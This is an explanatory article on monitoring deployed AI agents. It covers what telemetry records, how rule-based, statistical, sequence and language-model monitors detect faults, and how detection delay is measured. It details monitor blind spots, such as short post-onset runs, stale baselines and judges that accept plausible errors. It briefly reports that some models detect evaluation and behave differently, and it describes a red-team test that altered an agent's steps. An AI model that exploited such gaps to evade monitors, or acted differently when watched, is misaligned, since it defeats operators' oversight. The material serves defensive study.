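# How deployed AI systems are monitored, and how long their faults go undetected

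## What is recorded when an AI system runs

Monitoring a deployed AI system means recording what it does while people use it and searching those records for unwanted behaviour. The practice grew out of ordinary software maintenance. Websites and payment systems have long logged their own activity, and engineers read the logs to find out why a page is slow or a server has stopped. AI systems use the same kind of logging, but a language model can give a customer false information, or take an action nobody wanted, without any technical fault. How soon the operator (the organisation that runs the system and can stop it, whether or not it developed the model) finds out about such behaviour depends first on what was recorded.

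### Telemetry, logs and traces

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out automatically about its own activity. OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for generating, collecting and exporting it, handles three main kinds: metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number summed or averaged over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last five minutes. A log is a time-stamped record of events. The sample line in OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* records little more than that a server began to answer a request for a site's front page at 13:26:23 on 23 February 2021. Such lines usually lack context, such as which part of the program produced them and what happened next.

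A trace is the linked record of every step in one task, from the request to the final action. Engineers call each step a span. A span has a name, a start and end time, and attached details. When someone opens a web page, the request may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database. Each produces a span, and together the spans show how long each step took or where the request failed.

A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads telemetry and raises alerts. An alert is a message telling a person or another program that something in the records needs attention. Some monitors apply fixed rules, and others evaluate whole transcripts. Without a monitor, the telemetry stays in storage until somebody has a reason to look at it.

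### One task in ten steps

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to search a database, send an email or move money. In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop runs a customer-service agent. The model comes from an outside developer and runs on a cloud company's machines. A customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked.

1. The customer types her request into the shop's website.
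2. The shop's software checks her login and starts the agent under an account of its own, with permission to read orders and to issue refunds of up to £50.
3. The software sends the model the shop's standing instructions together with the customer's message.
4. The model writes a passage of reasoning: it needs the order record first.
5. The model outputs a call to the order-lookup tool, with the order number.
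6. The order database returns the record: one kettle, £40, arrived on Monday.
7. The model calls a search tool, which returns the shop's refund policy.
8. The model writes more reasoning: the policy covers breakages, and £40 is under the limit.
9. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount.
10. The payment service confirms, and the model writes a reply telling the customer that the money will arrive within five days.

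The lowest layer of telemetry covers infrastructure and network activity. It includes how busy the machines were, how long the database took to respond in step 6, and which addresses the shop's servers contacted. This data looks much the same for an AI agent as for any website, and it doesn't include the fact that the task involved kettles.

Identity and access records show which account did what, and under which permission. Here they would include the customer's login, the agent's account, and each request that the database or payment service allowed or refused. Agents make these records harder to interpret because a refund requested by a customer is issued under the agent's account, so an investigator needs another record to link the refund to the customer.

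The application layer makes that connection by joining the ten steps into one trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a proposed common format for such traces, has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version; the conversation's identifier; the model requested and the model that responded; the reason the model stopped writing; any error; and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Each tool call has its own span, which includes the tool's name.

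Above this come the model's inputs and outputs, which is to say the text itself: the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the contents of each tool call, the reply. One might expect this to be the first thing anybody records. But under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* the default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs, and the arguments and results of tool calls are likewise opt-in. The reasons are practical. The text is often bulky and may be private, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and a company may want engineers to read error rates without also reading customers' messages. A shop that accepts the defaults therefore has a trace showing that the refund tool ran at a certain minute and succeeded, without the amount or the order. (The payment service's own books would have both, but somebody would have to go and match them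 up.)

The last layer is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, as in steps 4 and 8. It is the closest thing in the records to an explanation of why the agent did something. The shop can store it only if the model's developer passes it on. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and found that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs and running times, but less often include reasoning and permissions. When the reasoning is missing, some tools have a language model reconstruct the likely reasoning from what the agent read and wrote. That may help an engineer find a bug, but it is an inference made afterwards and shouldn't count as a record of what the model wrote at the time.

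Logging designs also differ in where they record. Most of those that Wang and colleagues compared sit inside the agent's software, where they can attach each event to the right task. A smaller group intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as the gateway between the agent and its tools. One of these, AgentSight, places probes in the operating system and at the point where the software encrypts its traffic, so it can observe the exchanges with the model and their effects on the machine from outside the application. Boundary recording can catch activity that the application's developers did not think to log, but the events arrive with less context, and someone has to work out which task they belonged to. If the shop had also given its agent a general command line, and the agent had used it to contact an outside server, the network record would show the connection, while the application trace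 might show only that a command ran. Only a few of the designs record both inside the application and at a boundary.

### Which layer shows which fault

A crash is easy to detect. If the order database stops responding at step 6, the infrastructure metrics show a jump in errors, and the trace shows a span that ended in a time-out. A simple rule can raise the alert without anyone reading the conversation.

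Now suppose that the database works and the refund goes through, but the model tells the customer to expect her money in five days when the policy in step 7 gives fourteen. Every span closes without an error. The fault is only in the text, so a person or a monitor has to compare the reply with the policy to find it, which is impossible if the shop never switched on content recording. Ordinary software has a mild version of this problem. The *Observability primer* gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the right shoes in the cart. A language model can produce a far wider variety of wrong outputs, and checks written in advance catch few of them.

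An unauthorised action can look like a crash or a wrong answer. Suppose a shop's agent attempts a refund of £400 when its limit is £50. If the payment service enforces the limit, it blocks the refund, and the refusal appears in the access records at once. If someone forgot to configure the limit, the payment goes through and the access records show a normal, permitted transaction from a valid account. Comparing the amount in the tool call with the shop's instructions then reveals the error. The chain of thought may also show whether the model misread a price or followed an instruction planted in the customer's message, which affects what the shop should fix. A company can therefore detect most crashes using the layers that are cheap to store and contain little personal data, but wrong answers and many unauthorised actions are visible only in the layers that cost the most to store and raise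 the most privacy problems.

### Parties and settings

Four parties were involved in the kettle refund: the developer that trained the model, the cloud host that supplied the machines, the shop that deployed the system (the operator) and the customer who used it. A company that offers a chatbot built on its own model is both developer and operator. When the roles are separate, each party holds different records. The cloud host has records of the state of the machines, and the shop has the application trace. If the developer serves the model itself, the text of each model call passes through its systems, but it can't directly see what the payment service did. The customer has only the reply, and may well be the first to notice that the money hasn't come.

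Practitioners often complain about this division. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects many of these complaints for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It cites earlier work showing that developers do not know how others are using their models unless a deploying organisation monitors that use, or hears about it from its customers, and passes the information back. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central party to receive this information. There is also disagreement about who should hold the records and who may read them.

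What can be recorded also depends on the setting. A public service such as a chatbot has many users, most of them strangers to the operator, and their privacy limits what the operator can keep. Participants in NIST's workshops pointed out that employees also use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record. Recording seems easier when a company's own staff or automated processes run the model internally, because the company controls both ends. In a vehicle fleet, the telemetry includes position, sensor readings and the driving software's decisions. A car generates more sensor data than a mobile connection can easily carry, so much of it stays on board unless something triggers an upload.

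In training and evaluation runs, the developer has a model work on large numbers of tasks to improve it or measure what it can do. If the model has real tools and a live internet connection, as it may, its mistakes can reach real systems just as a released product's would. For monitoring purposes, it makes little sense to treat such a model as undeployed, although Rao and colleagues' definition of "post-deployment" seems to exclude these runs. They define it as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation.

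### How monitoring differs from testing before release

In a test, the tester chooses the inputs, usually has some standard for a correct answer, and can discard the results. After release, users choose the inputs and the outputs have real consequences. Rao and colleagues note that correct labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. The shop can test its agent on a thousand invented refund requests with known answers, but it has no answer list for the requests that come in tomorrow.

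Even a thorough test can't fully predict how an AI system will behave in use. The same model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so passing a test doesn't guarantee that it will behave correctly later. Real use also brings combinations of users, documents and tools that no tester thought of, and these change over time while the test stays the same. Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so their behaviour under test may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Testing is still useful alongside monitoring, since a fault found in live use can become a test case for the next version.

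### The state of practice

In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, in which Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The refund agent can illustrate them.

| Category | What it measures | For the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system keeps working as intended | The share of refunds that follow the policy, month by month |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Time-outs and response times |
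| Human factors | The quality and transparency of its dealings with people | Whether customers understand the replies |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Messages that try to talk the agent into a false refund |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on people | Hard to see from a single shop's records |

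The categories come from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. One workshop was for staff of US federal agencies, one for invited outside experts, and the largest for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The document reports over 250 participants in total, but the attendance it lists for the three sessions (33, 26 and 157) adds up to 216. Nobody recorded the discussions. Two reviewers grouped statements from the organisers' notes by theme, and did the same with excerpts from the papers.

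The main finding is that people agree far more on the need for monitoring than on how to do it. Best practices, validated methods and even common terms are all "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and one asked what the plan was after an anomaly was found. Logging across distributed infrastructure, where parts of one task run on many separate machines, was a specific barrier. This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many companies monitor well or badly. The literature review also stopped at June 2025, which is a long time ago given how quickly AI agents change.

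More recent sources suggest that the problem persists. Wang and colleagues, whose review covers the period up to August 2026, still found that logs capture activity inside one agent much better than hand-offs between agents, or between an agent and outside systems. Participants in the NIST workshops had asked for standards that work across providers. OpenTelemetry's conventions are an attempt at such a standard for traces, but they are unfinished. The project labels them "Development", and TrueFoundry, a software vendor, noted that their repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Even a finished format would only partly solve the problem, because two systems can use the same field to record different things.

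## What counts as an anomaly and how monitors find one

An anomaly is recorded behaviour that departs from a stated baseline or rule, whether or not it causes harm. Telemetry records what an AI system did, but to identify an anomaly, a monitor also needs a description of what the system should have done, or at least of what it usually does.

### Anomaly, fault, drift, misuse and incident

Anomalies, faults and drift are different things. A fault is behaviour that fails to do what the operator intended, such as the shop's refund agent promising the money in five days when the policy gives fourteen. It is a fault even if it happens in every conversation and nobody finds it unusual. Drift is a gradual change in what a system receives or does. If the shop starts selling furniture, refunds get larger. The agent works as before, but a baseline set when the shop sold kettles is now out of date and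 will flag ordinary refunds.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses the system for something the operator forbids. It can happen even when the agent follows its instructions perfectly, as when a fraudster collects refunds with photographs of somebody else's broken kettle. An incident is an event that the operator has decided needs a response. A fault can therefore continue for months without becoming an incident, and many anomalies don't need a response.

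### Hard cases

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on the same kettle twice, a week apart, and the agent pays £40 both times. The second run looks normal against a baseline of past runs, because it uses the same tools in the same order for the same amount as hundreds of legitimate refunds, yet the shop has lost £40. It is an anomaly only under a rule that allows one refund per order, and a monitor can apply that rule only if it can look up earlier refunds. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) similarly concludes that telemetry alone can't reveal wrong but plausible numbers in a tool's results, and that a check needs some outside reference.

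A rare act can also be harmless. Suppose a hotel returns forty kettles at once, and the shop's agent looks up forty orders in a row. The detector correctly flags the run as unusual against the shop's history, but nothing is wrong, so the alert is a false alarm. An anomaly detector can find only the faults that show up as unusual behaviour.

Other behaviour is acceptable for one task and wrong for another. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, use a clinic triage agent that reads a patient's symptoms, recommends hospital departments and fetches a checklist for the visit. Sending a patient to psychiatry makes sense for psychological distress and makes no sense for back pain, although the tool calls are identical. The agent can also write files, because a patient may ask it to save the checklist, but searching the disk for sensitive documents is outside its purpose. Liu and colleagues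 therefore call a run normal only if it passes two tests:

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

A run is abnormal if its tools and their order don't match patterns from earlier runs, or if its steps don't make sense together, given the task. This definition is more useful than "unusual", but someone still has to supply the earlier runs and decide that they were acceptable.

### How researchers score a detector

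Most detectors give each run a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score raises an alert. Recall is the share of real faults that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that point to a real fault. Both change when the threshold moves, so researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold chosen. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half.

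Suppose three faulty runs score 9, 6 and 2, and four healthy runs score 1, 3, 4 and 5. The faulty run scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of one faulty and one healthy run, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be a poor alarm. Dubey ran a monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs that *AgentForesight* (2026) introduced, and got an AUROC of 0.745. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures. It tended to score failures higher than healthy runs, but few failures scored above the highest-scoring healthy runs.

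The main families of detector differ in what they read and what they compare it with.

| Family | Input | Baseline | Score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and thresholds | Selected fields in the records | Limits and conditions that a person wrote | Pass or fail | Misses faults that nobody anticipated |
| Statistical baselines | Numbers describing each step | Past runs, usually healthy ones | Distance from the usual | Breaks when the system changes; misses wrong content |
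| Models of tool-call sequences | Tool calls, their contents and order | Paths and conditions in past runs | Match or mismatch | Flags new but legitimate paths |
| Language-model judges | The trace, including its text | The task and the operator's policy | Verdict or suspicion rating | Accepts plausible errors |

### Fixed rules and thresholds

The oldest method is to write down a condition and check every event against it. For example, a rule might raise an alert for a refund above £50 or an error rate above 2% for five minutes. Rules are easy to run and explain, and they need no examples of past failures. But ordinary software keeps changing, and the changes can break them. A rule that looks for "payment refused" stops working when a developer changes the message to "payment declined". *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, describes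 keyword searches and manual inspection as common but brittle, because log formats change with updates and the events that matter are often rare.

For agents, a rule can check the pattern of a run as well as a single field. One detector that Wang and colleagues review looks for agents stuck in a loop. It flags a run only if the agent repeats the same sequence of calls with similar content each time, because an agent reading ten pages of search results also repeats its calls but is making progress.

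Dubey wrote several checks of this kind. The simplest looks for runs whose last step is empty or is a tool call with no answer after it. In a batch of 30 runs, it caught all seven that had stopped without finishing, with no false alarms. Another check uses the tool results the agent received to recompute any total the agent states, and it caught 60% of failures in a larger test. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%, and neither check flagged any of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those same runs, so a later test on 120 new runs is better evidence. In that test, the recomputation check alone caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms.

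An agent can sometimes repair a failure once it has been caught. Dubey returned 55 faulty runs to an earlier point and told the agent which check it had failed, without giving it the right answer. The agent then succeeded in 45% of cases, compared with 16% when it simply tried again.

These results are impressive partly because the tasks are easy to check. A sum has a right answer, and a fixed procedure has a list of required calls. Monitors could check the refund agent's payments in a similar way, but not its explanations of shop policy.

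### Statistical baselines

When nobody can write a rule for spotting an anomaly, a program can learn from past runs. If enough of those runs are labelled, it can learn to tell failures from successes directly. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) takes this approach, with labelled datasets of 4,275 and 894 examples from two multi-agent systems. But an operator with a new agent has few failures to learn from, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that such detectors need labels both for training and for choosing between versions. A program can instead learn only what healthy runs look like and measure how far a new run departs from them.

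After each step of a run, an adapter in Dubey's main monitor converts the telemetry into a vector, or list of numbers. The basic version has 43 numbers. Of these, 32 encode the step's text through a simple hash of three-character fragments, four describe how uncertain the model was about the words it produced, and seven cover the type of action, the time taken, the length of the output and any error. A 51-number version adds measures of behaviour, such as retries and similarity to the original task. The largest version adds nine more, about content, for a total of 60. One of these, for example, measures whether a tool's result is relevant to the query.

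A small neural network then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Dubey trains it only on healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds because most of the network consists of fixed random connections and training adjusts only the final layer. A step's surprise is the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, scaled by the usual errors in healthy runs.

An agent that leaves its task gradually may never produce one very surprising step. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, a method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum):

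S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

z(t) is the surprise at step t in standardised units, and κ is a fixed allowance subtracted at every step. In a healthy run the surprises are small, so the subtraction keeps returning the total to zero. If each step's surprise is 1 and the allowance is 0.5, the total grows by 0.5 a step and passes a threshold of 4 at the ninth step, even though no single step was unusual. The monitor keeps separate totals for text, uncertainty and actions and uses the largest, because averaging could hide a change that affects only four of the 43 numbers. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the level that only 5% of a separate batch of healthy runs exceed.

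Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds and the adapter adds a median of 674, so checking a step typically takes less than a millisecond, though the adapter alone took longer than that in the slowest 5% of steps. Scoring every step is therefore feasible, whereas it would be expensive if each check required a call to a language model.

Dubey collected 2,823 runs from three local models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, inserting faults at chosen steps so that each fault's exact starting point was known. Across nine sets of runs, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Adding the nine content measures raised the catch rate for corrupted content overall from 27% to 58%. The monitor showed the same weakness on ATBench, a set of runs that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe, where it flagged 51%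 of runs in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

Inserted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In the batch of 30 runs without inserted faults, 11 failed anyway, and three of these contained invented counts. The statistical monitors caught one of the three, and ranked the 11 failures no better than chance. Eleven failures is a small sample, and Dubey had used a setting that makes a model's output more random, which distorted the baseline. On the larger test where the recomputation check caught 60% of failures without a false alarm, the statistical monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63 healthy runs. For tasks that allow exact checks, relying on the statistical monitor alone seems hard to justify.

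### Recalibration after a model change

A baseline learned from one model's healthy runs may not apply to another model. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with matching tasks, tools and inserted faults. AUROC was 0.527, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, and the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised AUROC to 0.885, which shows that the faults were detectable and that the old baseline had caused the poor result.

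A similar test within the Qwen family is harder to interpret. Moving the monitor from the 7-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one also reduced its performance to chance, but recalibration raised its score only to 0.556. The smaller model's faults may be difficult to detect from this telemetry.

Other things besides the model have to stay the same. Dubey lists the randomness setting, the set of tools and the response times among the conditions that calibration runs must match. An operator that rents a model may not control all of these, and the developer may start running a new version on the same service. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a trace field for the name of the model that actually responded, and a change in that name is a reason to recalibrate.

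Computing a new baseline takes seconds, but the operator also needs runs from the new system (at least 15 in Dubey's set-up), and somebody has to confirm that they are healthy. If the new model is already quoting the wrong refund period and nobody notices, the fault becomes part of the baseline. Rules are less sensitive to a change of model. Without adjustment, Dubey's checks on totals and required calls caught all 110 failures in another set of Llama runs and flagged none of the ten healthy ones.

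### Why the number of steps after onset matters

A running total takes time to build up. Dubey measured this effect by comparing the CUSUM monitor with one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures, for each step separately, how far the step's numbers lie from the healthy average, allowing for their normal spread and the way they vary together. Over 1,002 runs with inserted faults, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the onset, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

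A monitor can look worse on one model than another because that model's runs have fewer steps left after a failure begins. At the same false-alarm budget, Dubey's monitor caught 57% of failures in a set of Qwen runs and only 38% in the matching Gemini set. The Qwen runs had a median of eight steps after the onset, while the Gemini runs had four. When Dubey compared runs with similar numbers of remaining steps, the rates were 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

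The AFTraj-2K result has the same explanation. Among failures with at least nine steps after onset, the CUSUM monitor caught 51% and the Mahalanobis monitor 17%. Neither caught any failures with three steps or fewer after onset. About 61% of the failures ended within three steps of onset and only 7% lasted for nine or more, so a low overall detection rate was almost inevitable. If an agent behaves correctly until it issues the wrong refund in its second-to-last step, this kind of monitor has very little evidence to accumulate. Comparisons of monitors across studies therefore need to account for how long the faulty runs continued.

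### Models of normal tool-call sequences

A third approach keeps the order of an agent's actions and discards most other measurements. TraceAegis, built by Liu and colleagues, reads each tool's inputs, outputs and position in the sequence from a gateway between the agent and its tools. It doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning, which an operator may not be able to get.

TraceAegis first uses many past runs to work out which orders of tool calls are normal. For example, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry. The clinic agent may call the tools for these in either order, but only after looking up the symptoms and asking for recommendations. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels, with tools that can swap places on the same level, below the tools that have to come first. It then splits each run into short units, so this patient's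 visit becomes one path ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.

Next, a language model extracts the conditions under which each path occurred. For example, if one run sends a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics and another sends a patient with arm pain there, the model merges them into a rule that either symptom can lead to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if any of its units has not appeared before. Otherwise, a language model compares the run's conditions with the stored rule. For instance, sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department triggers an alert.

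Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated agents for clinic triage and company purchasing. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal runs, 150 with a malicious or unfamiliar path, and 150 with a familiar path that didn't fit the request. Using the model GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis had 97% recall and 93% precision on the clinic agent's runs. Without the learned structure, the same model had 78% recall and 98% precision. These scores are consistent with a test in which half the runs were abnormal. Abnormal runs are presumably rare in live use, so precision would be much lower there.

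For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar paths with each of five language models. Its results on familiar paths with the wrong meaning depended on the model, and it missed 20 of 150 with GPT-OSS-120B and 86 with the smaller Gemma 3. Such paths are harder to catch because deciding whether a supplier audit belongs with the equipment division requires some understanding of the request, while recognising a new order of calls mostly requires checking it against known ones.

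The method's baseline can also become outdated because, by design, new runs can add relationships between tools but never cancel old ones. If the shop abolishes a refund procedure, the old path still counts as normal until someone rebuilds the baseline, and a faulty run that gets into the history stays there too. The paths of new legitimate procedures, meanwhile, look abnormal at first. Detectors that look for an unusual shape in a run also have difficulty with omissions. As *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* explains, a run with something left out still looks like ordinary text and tool use.

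### Language models as judges

A language model can read the whole trace, including the text, and judge it against the task. In principle this covers the cases the other methods miss, since a model given the refund policy can detect that five days should have been fourteen. Six of the nine anomaly-detection studies in the survey by Wang and colleagues use this method, and the other three calculate signals from the trace.

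The studies differ mainly in how they prepare the material. Some use the task's specification and invented example runs to adapt the judge to the task. For long traces, some divide the run into parts and judge them in sequence or in a hierarchy, and one first extracts the relevant fragments and passes only those to the judge. Shortening the trace makes the work manageable, but Wang and colleagues warn that if a decisive passage is removed, it can't be recovered later in the analysis. A judge may also have to locate the problem, which is harder than detecting that a run went wrong. In earlier work that Dubey cites, automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in 14.2%.

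Dubey planned a two-stage system in which a judge would examine only suspicious runs, and assumed the judge would catch 90% of faults and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. When tested as the judge on 161 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. Using the measured rates instead of the assumed ones reduced the system's detections from 82% to 43% of those the assumed judge would have made by checking every step, though the system still needed only a small fraction of the calls.

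*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a broader test of judges on agents that claim success when they have failed. No combination of the five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. Stronger models may do better, and a low score with one prompt doesn't show that the method can't work. But an operator can't assume that a judge is reliable just because its explanations read well.

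Judges seem to complement statistical monitors. In Dubey's test, the judge caught all 21 cases of an agent abandoning its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted material had entered the agent's working text. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted cases in the same runs. A language model may accept a damaged document as the basis for a sensible answer, while a statistical monitor can detect the damage from measurements of the text alone.

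### Benchmarks and real deployments

It is hard to tell how well any of these methods works on an agent with real customers. The comparison by Wang and colleagues lists seven of the nine anomaly-detection methods as having worked on more than one agent system, and four as able to operate while the agent was running, but it has no category for use in a live service. Working on several agents suggests that a method generalizes, but all of those agents may have been performing benchmark tasks.

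Judging from the individual studies, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks or constructed runs. *AgentForesight* uses coding and mathematics problems, the question-answering benchmarks GAIA and HotpotQA, and some other agent tasks. Dubey calls the main test sets "real deployments", and the models did run live, but the paper's introduction counts only 770 of the 2,823 runs as using real tools, and its limitations section describes the tasks as mock-tool and research-loop work. Neither study tests monitoring on a service with customers.

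Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis in an internal security exercise at a technology company. The target was a production agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent normally verifies a finding before writing the report, but in one test the attackers caused it to write the report first. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94%. This shows that the method can handle the workflow of a production system. But the team created the anomalies itself in an authorised sandbox, so the figure doesn't estimate how many natural faults the system would catch. They also give no false-alarm rate for the agent's everyday work.

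Fixed rules have the longest record in live systems, though mostly in conventional software, where a fault is more likely to leave an error message. For agents, better evidence would require operators to run a monitor on ordinary traffic and find out what it missed. The monitor's own alerts can't show this, so operators would need a second source, such as customer complaints or a random sample of runs that people read in full.

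## Detection delay and how to measure it

A monitor may catch a fault too late to prevent much of the harm. Detection delay, also called detection latency, is the time from onset, when the faulty behaviour begins, to the first correct alert. A false alarm about something else in the meantime doesn't count as detection. Many published figures are based on different start or end points, which can change the delay by days.

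### The stages after a fault

Suppose the online shop moves its refund agent to a new model on a Monday morning, and the agent starts promising customers refunds in five days, when the policy is fourteen. To save storage, the shop keeps the full text of only one conversation in ten. A monitor reads the stored conversations overnight.

| Stage | In the shop | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The agent makes its first wrong promise | Monday 09:00 |
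| First recorded evidence | The shop stores a conversation that contains the error | Monday 11:00 |
| Scoring | The monitor starts on that night's conversations | Tuesday 02:00 |
| Alert | The monitor flags the error | Tuesday 02:10 |
| Recognition as an incident | An engineer reads the alert and decides that it needs a response | Tuesday 10:00 |
| Attribution to a cause | She traces the error to the new model | Wednesday 15:00 |
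| Containment | The shop goes back to the old model | Wednesday 16:00 |
| Notice to those affected | The shop emails the customers | Friday 12:00 |

The detection delay here is 17 hours and 10 minutes. Two hours passed because the shop stores so few conversations, another fifteen because the monitor runs at night, and the monitor took the last ten minutes to run. Running it every hour would therefore remove most of the delay, while a faster monitor would save at most ten minutes.

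The stages can also happen in a different order, and some may not happen at all. The shop could have gone back to the old model before anyone knew the cause, and a customer might have complained on Monday afternoon, hours before the alert. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) count a customer's report as detection in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a study of incidents at Microsoft. That seems reasonable, since the operator then knows about the problem, but a delay that ends with a complaint is not evidence that the monitor works. Anyone who publishes a delay figure should therefore state who or what found each fault.

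Three other measures cover different parts of the same line. Dwell time comes from computer security, and Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks* defines it as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before detection. It is the closest relative of detection delay, but it starts with an intruder's arrival, and an AI system can go wrong without an intruder. Time to respond usually runs from the alert, or from recognition, to the first action or to containment. In the shop, containment came almost 38 hours after the alert and 30 hours after recognition. Time to disclose ends with the notice to customers, which came 74 hours after recognition but 99 hours after onset. (Laws that set reporting deadlines have to choose a starting point too.)

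Measures with similar names can overlap. Ranganathan and colleagues measure time to detect from onset to detection, and time to diagnose from detection to diagnosis. But they measure time to mitigate from onset, so it includes the detection delay, and adding the three together would count some hours twice.

Timing each stage separately shows where an organisation loses time. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into a ticketing system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and used AI agents for the rest of the attack. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) cites the institute's published times of 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response, and another nine hours to contain it. Detection took about 1% of the total, so a quicker alert would hardly have helped. The volunteers had to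 assemble in person, and a company with a night shift would presumably have responded faster.

### What "within 30 minutes" covers

A company could keep a promise to review every agent session within 30 minutes of its end and still take hours to detect a fault. If an agent starts misbehaving an hour into a 12-hour run, and the review takes place 30 minutes after the run ends, the detection delay is 11.5 hours.

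The company's promise covered only the time from the end of the session to the review, so the detection delay grows with the length of the session. The company could give its agents longer tasks, and find out about faults much later, without changing its published figure. If it instead reviewed each step within 30 minutes, the delay would be at most half an hour, provided the reviewer recognised the fault.

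Scheduled checks also add to detection delay. If a monitor runs once every 24 hours and faults begin at random times, a fault waits 12 hours on average before the monitor starts, and nearly 24 hours in the worst case. If someone claims that the monitor "finds faults in ten minutes", the ten minutes may cover only its running time and leave out this wait.

*Diviner* (2026) states the starting point for its delay measurement. Diviner is an AI agent that investigates the causes of failures in large computer systems. Counting from when it accepts a trigger, it reaches a final conclusion in a median of about 15 minutes, and within 24 minutes in 95% of cases. Its developers say that this measures the agent's own delay. They also tested earlier triggers. An investigation normally starts when symptoms are bad enough to open an incident for human responders. With more sensitive triggers, Diviner's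 output arrived a median of about half an hour sooner, and in 40% of cases it was ready before the ordinary investigation would have begun. The half-hour gain is about twice the agent's median running time, so the starting point mattered more than the speed of the investigation.

*AIR* (2026), which tests a system for handling incidents during an agent's run, measures delay from a different starting point. Its "check time" runs from when a rule is triggered to when the system decides that an incident has occurred, so it excludes any time the agent misbehaved without triggering a rule. *AIR* warns that these single-step measurements are not directly comparable with dwell time, which often spans days or months.

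Hours may not be the best unit for measuring detection delay in agents. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At that rate, an agent would issue about 17,000 commands during the 11.5 hours in the example. Two operators with the same delay in hours can have very different amounts of damage to undo, so it would be useful if they also reported how many actions the agent took before the alert.

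### Why averages mislead

Suppose a company found six faults last year, each one hour after onset. Its mean detection delay is one hour. Then it searches its old records and finds four more faults, each of which had gone unnoticed for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The new mean is

(6 × 1 + 4 × 2,160) ÷ 10 = 864.6 hours

which is 36 days. The median, the middle value when the delays are put in order, is still one hour, because more than half of the faults were found quickly. If the search had turned up eight old faults, the median would have changed too.

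| Faults known | Mean delay | Median delay | Share found within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six quick | 1 hour | 1 hour | 100% |
| Six quick, four slow | 36 days | 1 hour | 60% |
| Six quick, eight slow | 51 days | 90 days | 43% |

The rows describe the same monitors and differ only in how much the company knows about the faults they missed. Before the search, the average left out the slow faults, because nobody can calculate a delay for an undiscovered fault. A company that searches its records can therefore report worse figures than a competitor that never does and keeps its one-hour average.

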